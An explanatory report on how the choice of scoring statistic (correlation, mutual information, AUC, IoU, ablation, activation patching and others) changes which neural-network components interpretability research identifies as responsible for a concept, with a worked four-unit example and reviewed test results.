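# How the choice of scoring statistic decides which parts of a neural network look responsible

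## What the scores measure and how rankings are compared

A neural network computes its output by passing numbers through layers of simple parts. Training, rather than a programmer, determines what each part does, and interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out what that is. Researchers commonly pick a concept or behaviour, score every part by how strongly it is linked to that concept or behaviour, and examine the parts with the highest scores. Claims that one neuron detects French text, or that a few attention heads produce a model's refusals, often start from such a ranking. Several different statistics can be used as the score, and they often rank different parts highest, so readers need to know which one was used.

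### Components and the usual procedure

In this report, a component is any part of a network that a researcher can score. The simplest component is a unit, which produces one number, its activation, for each input. Neurons in language models are units, and so are channels in convolutional networks, which are designed for images. A channel has an activation at every position in an image, so each position can count as a separate input. For a language model, an input is usually one token (a word or part of a word) read in its context.

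Most language models today are transformers. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the computation as a running sum. Every token has a vector $h$, and layer $l$ adds two terms to it:

$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + f^{l}$$

The term $a^{l}$ comes from attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. The term $f^{l}$ comes from a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately and contains the neurons in the narrow sense. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) uses "neuron" more broadly, for any single coordinate of any component's output. Under that definition, a layer of BERT base, an early language model that many studies use, has 768 neurons, and each of its attention heads has 64. A head therefore outputs a vector for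 each token, and correlating the head with a concept takes an extra step to turn that vector into one number. Researchers more often rank heads by interfering with them.

Many neurons are polysemantic, which means that they activate for several unrelated things, and this makes them harder to study. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to re-describe a layer's activations $h$ in terms that are easier to study. It computes a long vector $f(h) = g(W_{enc}h + b_{enc})$, where $g$ is a simple non-linear function, and reconstructs $h$ as $\hat{h} = W_{dec}f(h) + b_{dec}$. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of $f(h)$, and the penalty keeps all but a few entries at zero on any given input. Each entry, together with its direction in the decoder, is an SAE feature. Like a neuron, an SAE feature has one activation per input, so every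 score for neurons also works for SAE features.

The ideal method would find the $k$ neurons that together best predict a concept, but this requires searching all subsets of size $k$. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem as NP-hard, which in effect means it can't be solved exactly at scale. The usual shortcut is to score each neuron separately and keep the $k$ with the highest scores. Because this ignores how neurons work together, it can select two neurons that duplicate each other and miss two that are informative only in combination.

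Observational scores are statistics computed from recorded activations and labels or outputs. Interventional scores measure or estimate how the network's output changes when a researcher changes a component. A researcher may want to know whether a component carries information about a concept (information), responds to that concept and little else (selectivity), or affects the network's output (dependence). Observational scores give evidence about information and selectivity, but only an intervention, or a gradient that approximates one, gives direct evidence about dependence.

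### Scores for information

Let $a$ be a unit's activation and let $c$ be 1 on inputs with the concept and 0 on the others. The difference of means is

$$d = \mu_1 - \mu_0$$

the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, proposed a ranking of this kind under the name Probeless, because it needs no trained classifier. They take absolute values, and for an attribute with more than two values they add up the differences over all pairs. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, define the same method without the absolute value, which sends a neuron that falls silent on the concept to the bottom of the list instead of the top.

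Pearson correlation measures how closely the activation and the label follow a straight line. For a concept that is simply present or absent, in a fraction $p$ of inputs, it reduces to

$$r = \frac{(\mu_1 - \mu_0)\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sigma_a}$$

where $\sigma_a$ is the standard deviation of the unit's activation. So correlation is the difference of means measured against the unit's own spread. The plain difference favours units whose activations are large in general.

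Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowledge of the activation reduces uncertainty about the concept:

$$I(a;c) = H(c) - H(c \mid a)$$

Here $H(c)$ is the uncertainty about the concept before observing the unit, which is 1 bit for a concept present in half the inputs and about 0.08 bits for one present in 1 per cent. The score does not depend on whether activation rises or falls when the concept is present, so a neuron that is inactive on every French token scores as high as one that fires on every French token. A unit that takes middling values on the concept and extreme values elsewhere can also score well, even when its difference of means is zero. The practical disadvantage is that one has to estimate a whole distribution from a finite sample, and the result depends somewhat on the estimator.

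AUC is the chance that a random input with the concept activates the unit more than a random input without it, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUC} = P(a^{+} > a^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(a^{+} = a^{-})$$

A value of 0.5 means no separation and 0 means perfect separation in reverse. The score depends only on the order of the activations, so stretching or squashing the unit's scale doesn't change it. It also doesn't depend on how common the concept is, because each comparison draws one input from each group. The score's name varies between papers. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) calls it "inverse AUC" because it treats the activation as the thing to predict and the concept as the predictor. Its precision and recall are swapped relative to the definitions here for the same reason.

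A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to detect the concept from activations. The usual linear probe estimates the probability of the concept as $\text{sigmoid}(w \cdot a + b)$, where $a$ is now a vector of activations. One of two ways to get a ranking from probes is to train one on each neuron alone, which Gurnee and colleagues call a 1-sparse probe, and rank the neurons by how well their probes predict held-out examples. Gurnee and colleagues measure this with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, instead of accuracy. Accuracy can be misleading for rare concepts, because a probe that always outputs "absent" is 99 per cent accurate when the concept is present in 1 per cent of inputs.

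The other way is to train one probe on all the neurons and rank them by the size of their weights, $|w_j|$. Each neuron's weight depends on the other neurons in the probe as well as on the neuron itself. Training minimises the prediction loss plus a penalty, $\lambda_1\lVert w\rVert_1 + \lambda_2\lVert w\rVert_2^2$, and the choice of penalty affects the ranking. The L1 term pushes most weights to exactly zero, so if two neurons are nearly identical, one of them may get a weight of zero. The L2 term spreads the weight over both. Fan and colleagues explain that L1 suits a search for a few specialised neurons, while L2 suits a search for groups that encode a concept jointly.

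Even randomly chosen neurons can carry enough information for a classifier to do well. When Fan and colleagues trained classifiers on BERT activations to recognise parts of speech, 100 random neurons gave an average accuracy of 0.92, while the top 100 from four ranking methods gave 0.95 to 0.98. The gap was wider with 30 neurons, where random ones gave 0.81 and top-ranked ones gave 0.91 to 0.95. High accuracy for a chosen set is therefore weak evidence that the set is special. Antverg and Belinkov add that accuracy mixes up the quality of the ranking with the quality of the classifier. In some of their tests, one classifier did better with a random or even deliberately reversed ranking than another did with its own ranking.

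### Scores for selectivity

A neuron that fires on both French text and chess notation carries information about French, but "French neuron" would be a poor name for it. The chess activations lower its selectivity score. Most selectivity scores use a threshold above which the neuron counts as active. Precision is the share of activating inputs that have the concept, and recall is the share of inputs with the concept that activate the neuron. Gurnee and colleagues interpret low precision with high recall as a sign that the neuron is polysemantic or tracks something broader than the label. High precision with low recall suggests that it tracks something narrower, such as French nouns when the label is French.

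Intersection over union, or IoU, puts both kinds of error into one number:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{inputs where the unit is active and the concept present}}{\text{inputs where either holds}}$$

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced this way of scoring units. It compared the activation maps of convolutional channels with labels for visual concepts. The labels applied to individual pixels for objects, parts, materials and colours, and to the whole image for textures and scenes. The paper set each unit's threshold so that only 0.5 per cent of positions had activations above it, and called the unit a detector for a concept if the IoU was above 0.04.

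That cut-off looks low, partly because the activation threshold limits how high IoU can be. The intersection cannot be larger than the smaller of the two sets, and the union cannot be smaller than the larger. A unit active at 0.5 per cent of positions can thus reach an IoU of at most 0.05 against a concept that covers 10 per cent of them, however well it has learned the concept. IoU therefore partly measures whether the share of positions above the threshold happens to match the concept's frequency. F1, computed from the same thresholded activations, gives the same ranking because it equals $2\,\text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$, which rises whenever IoU rises. Oikarinen and colleagues accordingly report the two as one.

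Correlation falls between information and selectivity. It needs no threshold, but strong activations on inputs without the concept lower it by raising both $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_a$.

An experiment by Bau and colleagues shows that a layer's units can become less selective for concepts while the layer keeps the same information. They took the 256 units of the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and applied a random rotation, so that each new unit was a mixture of all the old ones. The rotation lost no information, because the later layers could undo it and classify exactly as before. But the number of distinct human-named concepts that matched at least one unit fell by 80 per cent.

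All these observational scores also depend on which inputs are used as negative examples. Gurnee and colleagues describe searching for a politician neuron. If the negative examples are names of people who are not politicians, a neuron for political content in general will score just as well as a politician neuron. If they are random tokens, a neuron for people of any kind will. The top-ranked neurons can therefore differ between the two datasets, even though both use the label "politician".

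### Scores for dependence

A unit can match a concept closely even if the rest of the network does not use it. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that a good IoU in *Network Dissection* does not show whether removing the unit would affect how the network handles the concept. Antverg and Belinkov similarly distinguish between the information that a language model's representation encodes and the information that the model uses.

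To measure use, a researcher first needs a number $m$ that summarises the output. A common choice is the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right answer minus its raw score for a chosen wrong one. Ablation then removes a component's contribution and records the damage:

$$\text{effect of } j = m(x) - m(x;\, a_j \leftarrow a^{*})$$

The replacement value $a^{*}$ may be zero, the component's mean over a dataset, or its value on another input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, slightly prefer the mean to zero, reasoning that an activation of zero has no special meaning.

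Activation patching takes the replacement from a carefully matched second input. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the model. The clean run is on "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher stores the activations. The corrupted run is on "The Colosseum is in". The patched run repeats the Colosseum prompt, but with one component's activation overwritten by its stored Eiffel Tower value. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the component matters for the difference between the two prompts. With $LD$ for the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome", the score is

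$$\frac{LD_{patched} - LD_{corrupted}}{LD_{clean} - LD_{corrupted}}$$

which is 0 when the patch does nothing and 1 when it restores the clean behaviour in full.

Patching is more specific than ablation, because zeroing a component disturbs everything it does, whereas patching disturbs only what differs between the prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda note that replacing the Colosseum prompt's activations with those from "The Louvre is in" picks out the components that handle the landmark. Activations from an Italian version of the prompt instead pick out those that represent the language, and may miss the factual recall entirely. The pair of prompts defines the concept being measured, as the labels do in an observational score.

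The result also depends on the direction of the patch. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run (denoising) tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run (noising) tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with a component C that reads from A and B. If C needs both, noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one restores nothing because the other is still corrupted. If C needs only one of them, denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising only one doesn't break it because the other still works. This second case occurs in real models when an attention head has a backup elsewhere in the model.

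Patching requires a separate run for every component on every prompt. Attribution patching replaces all those runs with an estimate from the gradient, the rate at which the output metric changes for a small nudge to the activation. In the notation of Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, $F(t)$ is the metric when each component $i$ moves a fraction $t_i$ of the way to its value on the other prompt. The exact effect of component $i$ and its estimate are

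$$\Delta_i = F(v_i) - F(0), \qquad g_i = \frac{\partial F}{\partial t_i}(0)$$

where $v_i$ moves component $i$ all the way and leaves the rest alone. In plainer terms $g_i$ is the change in activation times the gradient, and one backward pass gives it for every component at once.

The estimate assumes that the output responds linearly to the activation. Suppose the metric equals the activation up to a ceiling of 1, and patching would take the activation from 3 to 0. The true effect is a drop from 1 to 0, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so the estimate is also zero and a component that matters drops out of the ranking. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identifies two causes of such false negatives and proposes corrections. The errors are also uneven. In an example on the small language model GPT-2, Zhang and colleagues found that four components accounted for 80 per cent of the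 total error. Attribution thus estimates the effect of an intervention, and measuring that effect requires running the patch.

### Ranking components and ranking concepts

The scores form a table with a row for each component and a column for each concept. Sorting a column ranks neurons by how well they match one concept, such as past tense. Sorting a row ranks concepts by how well they match one neuron. Sajjad and colleagues call these neuron search and concept search, respectively. *Network Dissection* sorts rows, since it labels each unit with its best-matching concept. Both tasks use the same formulas, but different scores can work better for each.

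This happens because correlation is the difference of means multiplied by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ and divided by the unit's spread. Down a column the concept is fixed, so $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ is constant and only the units' spreads can make correlation rank them differently from the difference of means. Along a row the spread is constant, but $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ varies with the concept. It is 0.5 for a concept present in half the inputs and about 0.1 for one present in 1 per cent, so the rare concept needs about five times the difference in means to reach the same correlation. The best unit for "dog" may have "fur" as its own best concept, so evidence that a score finds the right label for a unit does not establish that it finds the right unit for a label.

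### Comparing two ranked lists

Rank correlation compares two rankings of all the components. Spearman's version is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Kendall's version takes the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides the result by the total number of pairs. Both run from −1 to 1.

Neither measure reliably shows whether two rankings agree at the top of the list, where interpretability claims are made. For example, two rankings of 768 neurons could be identical except that the neurons ranked 1 to 10 in one are ranked 11 to 20 in the other, and vice versa. Their Spearman correlation would be 0.99997, but their top-ten lists would have no neurons in common. Fan and colleagues raise a related problem at the bottom of the list, where neurons unrelated to the concept appear in more or less random order. They therefore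 keep only the top of each list. Two lists shortened this way generally contain different neurons, so ordinary rank correlation no longer applies directly.

What remains is to count common members. For two lists of length $k$, the shared fraction $s$ is the number of components on both, divided by $k$. Jaccard overlap $J$ divides the same number by the count of components on either list. Since the two lists together contain $2k - sk$ different components,

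$$J = \frac{s}{2 - s}$$

Jaccard overlap uses the same formula as IoU but compares two lists instead of a unit and a concept. If two lists of equal length share 50 per cent of their members, their Jaccard overlap is 0.33. At 60 per cent it is 0.43, and at 80 per cent it is 0.67. Reports of "60 per cent" and "0.43" can therefore describe identical results.

Some overlap between lists arises by chance. A component on one random list of $k$ components has a $k/N$ chance of being on another, where $N$ is the total number of components, so two such lists share $k^2/N$ components on average. For lists of 100 from 768 neurons, that is about 13, with a standard deviation of about 3 and a Jaccard similarity of roughly 0.07. Three random lists would share fewer than two neurons on average. Antverg and Belinkov use the figure of 13 as their baseline. They found that the difference-of-means lists for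 grammatical number in Spanish and in French shared 70 neurons out of 100, far more than expected by chance.

The overlap expected by chance depends on the length of the lists and the size of the pool. Fan and colleagues, who averaged over lists of 10, 30 and 50 neurons, measured a Jaccard overlap of 0.021 for random selection. Two random lists of 100 features from a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 would share fewer than one feature on average, while two random lists that each take half of a layer would share half their members on average. The formula $k^2/N$ assumes that every component is equally likely to make a list. Under a score such as the difference of means, units with large activations can rank high for almost any concept, so lists for two unrelated concepts may overlap by more than $k^2/N$. Where that is a risk, the overlap between lists for unrelated concepts is a safer baseline.

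## A worked example in which the scores choose different units

A network with four units is small enough to compute every score by hand, and the scores already disagree about which unit comes first. Take 100 inputs, 10 of which contain the concept, and units that are either on (activation 1) or off (activation 0). Unit A fires on all 10 concept inputs and on 20 others. Unit B fires on 5 of the 10 and nowhere else. Unit C fires on exactly the 90 inputs without the concept, and unit D fires on every input. The output is

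$$\text{output} = 1 \times B + 2 \times D$$

so the network never uses A or C. The output averages 2.5 on concept inputs and 2 on the rest, and B alone produces that difference.

| Score | A | B | C | D | Top unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.10 | B |
| Correlation | 0.51 | 0.69 | −1 | undefined | B |
| AUC | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 | A |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.194 | 0.186 | 0.469 | 0 | C |
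| Accuracy of a trained one-unit probe | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | C |
| Mean output drop on concept inputs, zero-ablation | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | D |
| Mean output drop on concept inputs, mean-ablation | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | B |

Depending on the score, a researcher looking for the unit behind this concept would report A, B, C or D.

### The arithmetic for A and B

A is active on 30 inputs, including all 10 concept inputs, so its IoU is 10/30 = 0.33. B is active on 5 inputs, all of them concept inputs, so its IoU is 5/10 = 0.50.

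Correlation starts from the difference of means. A fires on all of the concept inputs and on 20/90 = 0.22 of the others, a difference of 0.78. For B the difference is 0.50. The concept's frequency contributes a factor of $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9} = 0.3$, and the units' standard deviations are 0.458 and 0.218:

$$r_A = \frac{0.778 \times 0.3}{0.458} = 0.51, \qquad r_B = \frac{0.5 \times 0.3}{0.218} = 0.69$$

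A has the larger difference of means, but it also varies more, and dividing by that variation puts B ahead. D never varies, so its correlation would require division by zero.

AUC compares each of the 10 concept inputs with each of the 90 others, for 900 pairs in total, and counts each tie as half. A is higher on the concept input in 700 pairs and ties in 200, so its AUC is (700 + 100)/900 = 0.89. B is higher in 450 and ties in 450, so its AUC is (450 + 225)/900 = 0.75. For on/off units, AUC always equals $(1 + d)/2$, where $d$ is the difference of means, so these two scores rank the units in the same order.

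For mutual information, the uncertainty about the concept before observing any unit is 0.469 bits. When A is silent (70 inputs), the concept is certainly absent. When A fires (30 inputs), the concept is present a third of the time, which leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty. When B fires, the concept is certainly present, and when B is silent (95 inputs), 5 concept inputs remain among them, which leaves 0.297 bits. Therefore

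$$I_A = 0.469 - 0.30 \times 0.918 = 0.194, \qquad I_B = 0.469 - 0.95 \times 0.297 = 0.186$$

A one-unit probe estimates the probability that the concept is present when the unit fires and when it doesn't, and outputs "present" if that probability is above one half. Even when A fires, the probability is only a third, so A's probe always outputs "absent" and is right on 90 inputs. B's probe is wrong only on the 5 concept inputs that B misses.

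Ablating A changes nothing, because the output doesn't depend on it. Setting B to zero lowers the output by 1 on half of the concept inputs, an average drop of 0.5. B's mean over all 100 inputs is 0.05, so mean-ablation lowers the average output on concept inputs by 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45. If B's mean were taken over concept inputs only, it would be 0.5 and the average drop would be zero.

### IoU and F1 always give the same order

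F1 is missing from the table because, as noted earlier, it ranks units in the same order as IoU. To prove this, let TP be the number of inputs where the unit is active and the concept present, FP the number where only the unit is active, and FN the number where only the concept is present. Then

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}, \qquad \text{F1} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Subtracting F1 from 2 gives $2(TP + FP + FN)/(2\,TP + FP + FN)$, and dividing F1 by that leaves

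$$\frac{\text{F1}}{2 - \text{F1}} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN} = \text{IoU}$$

When F1 goes up, the numerator on the left grows and the denominator shrinks, so IoU goes up too. A, B, C and D have F1 scores of 0.50, 0.67, 0 and 0.18, which rank them in the same order as their IoUs. For this reason, *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to choosing scores for image analysis, says there is no value in combining the two.

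*From Formulas to Protocols* (2026) points out that the equivalence holds only if both scores come from the same counts, and that averaging over images can break it. Suppose one unit has an IoU of 0.50 on each of two images, while another has 1.00 on the first and 0.05 on the second. The second unit has the higher average IoU (0.525 against 0.50), but the first has the higher average F1 (0.67 against 0.55). Adding up the counts over all the images before computing either score avoids the problem.

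### Why the other scores disagree

The scores disagree about A and B mostly because the concept is rare. A fires on only 22 per cent of the inputs without the concept, but there are so many of these inputs that its false alarms outnumber its correct firings by two to one. If the concept were present in half the inputs and both units kept their firing rates, A's IoU would rise to 0.82 while B's stayed at 0.50. A would also overtake B on correlation (0.80 against 0.58) and probe accuracy (0.89 against 0.75). AUC would not change. If the concept were present in only 1 per cent of inputs, mutual information would also switch, from favouring A to favouring B (0.035 bits for B against 0.021 for A). In the table, A's probe is no more accurate than D's, although D carries no information. Oikarinen and colleagues trace most of the failures in their sanity checks of such scores to rare concepts.

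C's rank depends on whether the score ignores the sign of the relationship between C and the concept. C has the lowest possible correlation and AUC, but the highest possible mutual information and probe accuracy. Taking the absolute value of the correlation, or the distance of AUC from 0.5, would put C first on those scores too. Ignoring the sign is reasonable when looking for units that reveal whether the concept is present, as C does, and keeping it is reasonable when looking for units that become more active when the concept is present, which C does not. The distinction matters for studies such as *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026), which used mutual information and emergency-department records to look for neurons that respond to a single diagnosis in TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data.

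Thresholds don't matter for on/off units, but real activations are graded. Suppose A's activation is 2 on the concept inputs, 1 on the 20 others and 0 elsewhere. Its IoU is 0.33 with a threshold of 0.5, as in the table, but 1.00 with a threshold of 1.5, which puts it ahead of B. AUC needs no threshold and would be 1 for this graded unit. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the share of inputs that count as active as a setting, which they usually tune on a small set of units, separately for each score.

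A unit can also carry information that the network does not use. C identifies the concept perfectly, but ablating it has no effect because the output formula does not include C. Observational data cannot in general determine the effect of an intervention, even when the data include outputs. For example, since D is always 1, a network that computes $B + 2D$ and one that computes $B + 2$ have identical activations and outputs on all 100 inputs, but setting D to zero lowers the output by 2 in the first and has no effect in the second.

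In language models too, a component whose label fits a task may contribute nothing to it. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, searched the weights of four models for neurons and other directions that promote or suppress words to do with truth and falsity. They then measured how these affected the models' true-or-false verdicts on factual statements. One or two neurons in each model accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect. Some of the other directions had no effect, and others pushed against the verdict. The labels came from the weights rather than from recorded activations, so the experiment does not test IoU or correlation directly.

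D illustrates the remaining cause, a constant contribution. A unit's activation is its mean plus its variation around the mean. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, explains that zero-ablation removes both parts, while mean-ablation removes only the variation. D has a mean of 1 and no variation, so zero-ablation removes its entire activation and mean-ablation removes none of it.

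Large language models contain activations much like D. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a handful that are thousands of times larger than the median and nearly constant across inputs. Setting four of these to zero in LLaMA2-7B cut the model's average accuracy on a set of reasoning and question-answering tests from 69 to 37 per cent, but setting the same four to their means did not change it. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeats the test on more models using perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Zeroing raised perplexity on one text collection from 7.3 to over 18,000 in LLaMA-3.2-3B, but only from 6.08 to 6.23 in Phi-4. Mean replacement left both unchanged. A large, constant activation therefore does not always matter, even under zero-ablation.

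Whether D deserves its high score depends on what the researcher wants to know. The network needs the constant 2 to produce its usual output, but D does not help distinguish concept inputs from others. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) separate two ways an ablation can do damage. It can delete information about the input, and it can feed the rest of the network a misleading value, which they call spoofing. D carries no information about the input, so the entire drop of 2 from ablating it is spoofing. To minimize spoofing, Li and Janson replace a component with whichever constant does the least damage. On a task in which GPT-2 small must complete a sentence with the right name, this method did only 11 per cent as much damage as zero-ablation for the median component, so most of what zero-ablation measured there was not lost information. *Thinking Sparks!*, by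 contrast, keeps zero-ablation because the practical versions of mean-ablation it tried often barely separated one group of heads from another. It treats a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the heads under complete removal.

### Redundant units

Ablation can also miss a unit that the network does use. Suppose two identical units, R and S, both fire on the 10 concept inputs and nowhere else, and the next step needs only one of them:

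$$\text{output} = \min(1,\; R + S)$$

Both units have perfect observational scores. On a concept input, the sum is 2 and the output is 1. Setting only R or only S to zero reduces the sum to 1 but leaves the output unchanged, while setting both to zero reduces the output to 0. Each unit therefore has an individual effect of zero, which would put both at the bottom of a ranking by single ablations, even though their joint effect is 1.

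*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) used a network of this kind to show that gradient-based attribution also fails, because the sum is above the ceiling of 1 and both gradients are therefore zero.

Ablating every pair would expose the redundancy, but a layer of 768 neurons has 294,528 pairs, and larger groups are far more numerous. Denoising takes fewer tests, because on an input without the concept, switching on either R or S alone raises the output from 0 to 1. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call this arrangement an OR gate and compare noising with denoising to find such gates in GPT-2 small. Their candidates are the connections that matter when restored but not when removed. Removing one connection to a gate did little damage, but the selection method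 almost guarantees that result. Earlier research on the model had identified what its components do, and those feeding the same gate nearly always did the same job, which is better evidence of redundancy.

A single ablation can understate a unit's contribution even when no other unit duplicates it. Suppose a later unit K copies B, and the output is $B - 0.5K$. Removing B takes away 1 directly, but it also sets K to 0, which adds back 0.5, so the output drops by only 0.5. Ahmad and colleagues call components like K counterweights. They argue that these components oppose the signal all the time, and that an ablation merely stops the opposition. Researchers have often described such cases instead as self-repair, as if the component had reacted to the damage. Of the 81 truth-related directions that Ahmad and colleagues could test, 52 behaved as counterweights. They had chosen the directions for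 their readable labels, so the proportion may not hold for components in general.

### What more data would change

Some disagreements come from noisy estimates. The table contains only 10 concept inputs, and B's IoU is the share of them on which it fires. If B's true rate is one half, it has a 17 per cent chance of firing on three or fewer in a new sample of the same size, which would put its IoU below A's 0.33. With 1,000 concept inputs, the standard error of that share would fall from 0.16 to 0.016, and chance would be very unlikely to reverse the order. The gap of 0.007 bits between A and B in mutual information is even less reliable, because an on/off unit with no link to the concept would score about that much on average from 100 inputs by chance. Searching many units makes this worse, since the highest scores are more likely to be overestimates. Knauer and Rodner compared 2,304 neurons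 and found that their best neuron–concept pair was statistically significant for only two of four prediction tasks.

Even with a million inputs of the same kind and the same firing rates, A would still have the higher AUC and B the higher IoU, because the two scores treat false alarms differently. C would still rank first or last depending on how the score treats sign, and D would still matter only under zero-ablation. R and S would still look useless when considered one at a time. Settling these cases requires deciding what to measure or using a different intervention.

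An experiment on GPT-2 small shows that two rankings can disagree for reasons other than noise. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) zeroed each of the model's 144 attention heads in turn and measured the effect on a word-copying task. The rankings from two halves of the data had a Spearman correlation of 0.974, so noise was a minor problem. Huang also tried a version of the code that acted one step later, when the heads' outputs had already been mixed together, so it did not isolate any single head. The effects from the two versions had a correlation of only 0.06, and the two rankings shared none of their top five heads. More examples would have made both rankings more precise without bringing them closer together.

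## Tests on units whose concept is known

Researchers can check the scores on units whose correct label is already known. For example, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, has one output unit per class, and training pushes the goldfish unit to activate on goldfish. A score that ranks "fish" above "goldfish" as the label for this unit is wrong. Oikarinen and colleagues built two kinds of test on this idea and applied them to 18 scores.

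NeuronEval puts the scores into a common form. A vector $a$ lists a unit's activation on every input, and a vector $c$ lists whether each input has the concept, or the probability that it does. Every score is then a function $s(a, c)$. Besides their formulas, the 19 studies reviewed differ in their inputs, in the source of their labels (human raters, existing datasets or another model), and in whether an entry stands for an image, a pixel or a token. The common form separates those choices from the choice of formula. It also clarifies what some procedures measure. Researchers often show people the images that activate a unit most and ask whether a label fits them. This procedure measures the share of activating inputs that have the concept, and leaves out every input that has the concept but doesn't activate the unit.

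The paper swaps the usual names of precision and recall, as noted earlier, and uses two versions of AUC. In its "AUC", the label is whether the unit is active, and the concept vector provides the ranking. Its "inverse AUC" is the AUC used so far, with the concept as the label.

### Labels that are too narrow or too broad

The first pair of tests came from a small example. Its inputs are six photographs, showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a "pets" unit is active on the dogs and the cat.

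| Label | Photographs with the label | Precision (the paper's "recall") | Recall (the paper's "precision") | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Precision gives "animal" a perfect score, because every photograph that activates the unit shows an animal. Recall gives "dog" and "cat" perfect scores, because every dog and every cat activates the unit. Of the three, only IoU puts "pet" alone at the top.

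Oikarinen and colleagues turned these two mistakes into tests. Both start with a unit, its correct concept and the score for that pair. The missing-labels test deletes each positive label with probability one half, which imitates a concept that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds the label to random inputs until about twice as many have it, which imitates a concept that is too broad. The score should fall in both tests. The researchers rescaled every score to run from 0 to 1 and recorded the share of units whose score fell by more than 0.001. To pass, a score had to fall for more than 90 per cent of units in both tests, both for real units and for simulated ones whose activations match a concept exactly.

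Two of the scores are new here. Cosine similarity is correlation without the step of subtracting each vector's mean. AUPRC is the area under the precision–recall curve. To compute it, one ranks the inputs, moves a cut-off down the ranking, and finds the precision $P_i$ and recall $R_i$ of the inputs above each cut-off:

$$\text{AUPRC} = \sum_i (R_i - R_{i-1})\,P_i$$

Average precision is 1 when every positive input ranks above every negative one. When positives are rare, false alarms lower it more than they lower AUC, because they enter the calculation of precision directly. Here the concept vector provides the ranking, and the positives are the inputs on which the unit is active.

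The real units came from eight settings. They included output and hidden units of image classifiers, units trained to detect bird features such as wing colour, and the output units of GPT-2 for 500 common tokens. The table gives the average share of units for which each score fell.

| Score | Missing labels | Extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | passes |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | passes |
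| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | passes |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | passes |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | passes |
| Precision (the paper's "recall") | 99% | 0% | fails extra labels |
| AUC, activation as label (the paper's "AUC") | 95% | 59% | fails extra labels |
| Recall (the paper's "precision") | 46% | 100% | fails missing labels |
| AUC, concept as label (the paper's "inverse AUC") | 53% | 100% | fails missing labels |
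| Difference of means | 60% | 99% | fails missing labels |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | fails both |
| Spearman correlation | 64% | 49% | fails both |

Random labels might imitate real broad and narrow concepts poorly, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests on one classifier with labels from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy. They replaced each concept with its largest subclass or its smallest superclass, and the same scores passed.

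### Why rare concepts cause most of the failures

Precision and recall fail by construction. Extra labels can never lower precision, and random deletions leave recall unchanged on average. Most of the other failures occur only when the concept is rare. Take a unit that matches a concept perfectly, let the concept be present in a fraction $p$ of inputs, and delete half of its labels. The scores, which all started at 1, become

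$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{p}{2}, \qquad \text{AUC} = 1 - \frac{p}{2(2-p)}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{1}{2}, \qquad r = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{2-p}}$$

where AUC has the concept as its label. A single ImageNet class makes up 0.1 per cent of the images. At that frequency accuracy falls by 0.0005 and AUC by 0.00025, while IoU falls by half and correlation falls to 0.71. Accuracy gives credit for every input on which the unit is silent and the concept absent, and those inputs make up 99.9 per cent of the total. AUC compares the remaining positive inputs with a huge number of negatives, nearly all of which are silent as before. IoU leaves out the inputs where neither holds. Spearman correlation has a related problem, because it depends mostly on the order of the many inputs that have nothing to do with the concept.

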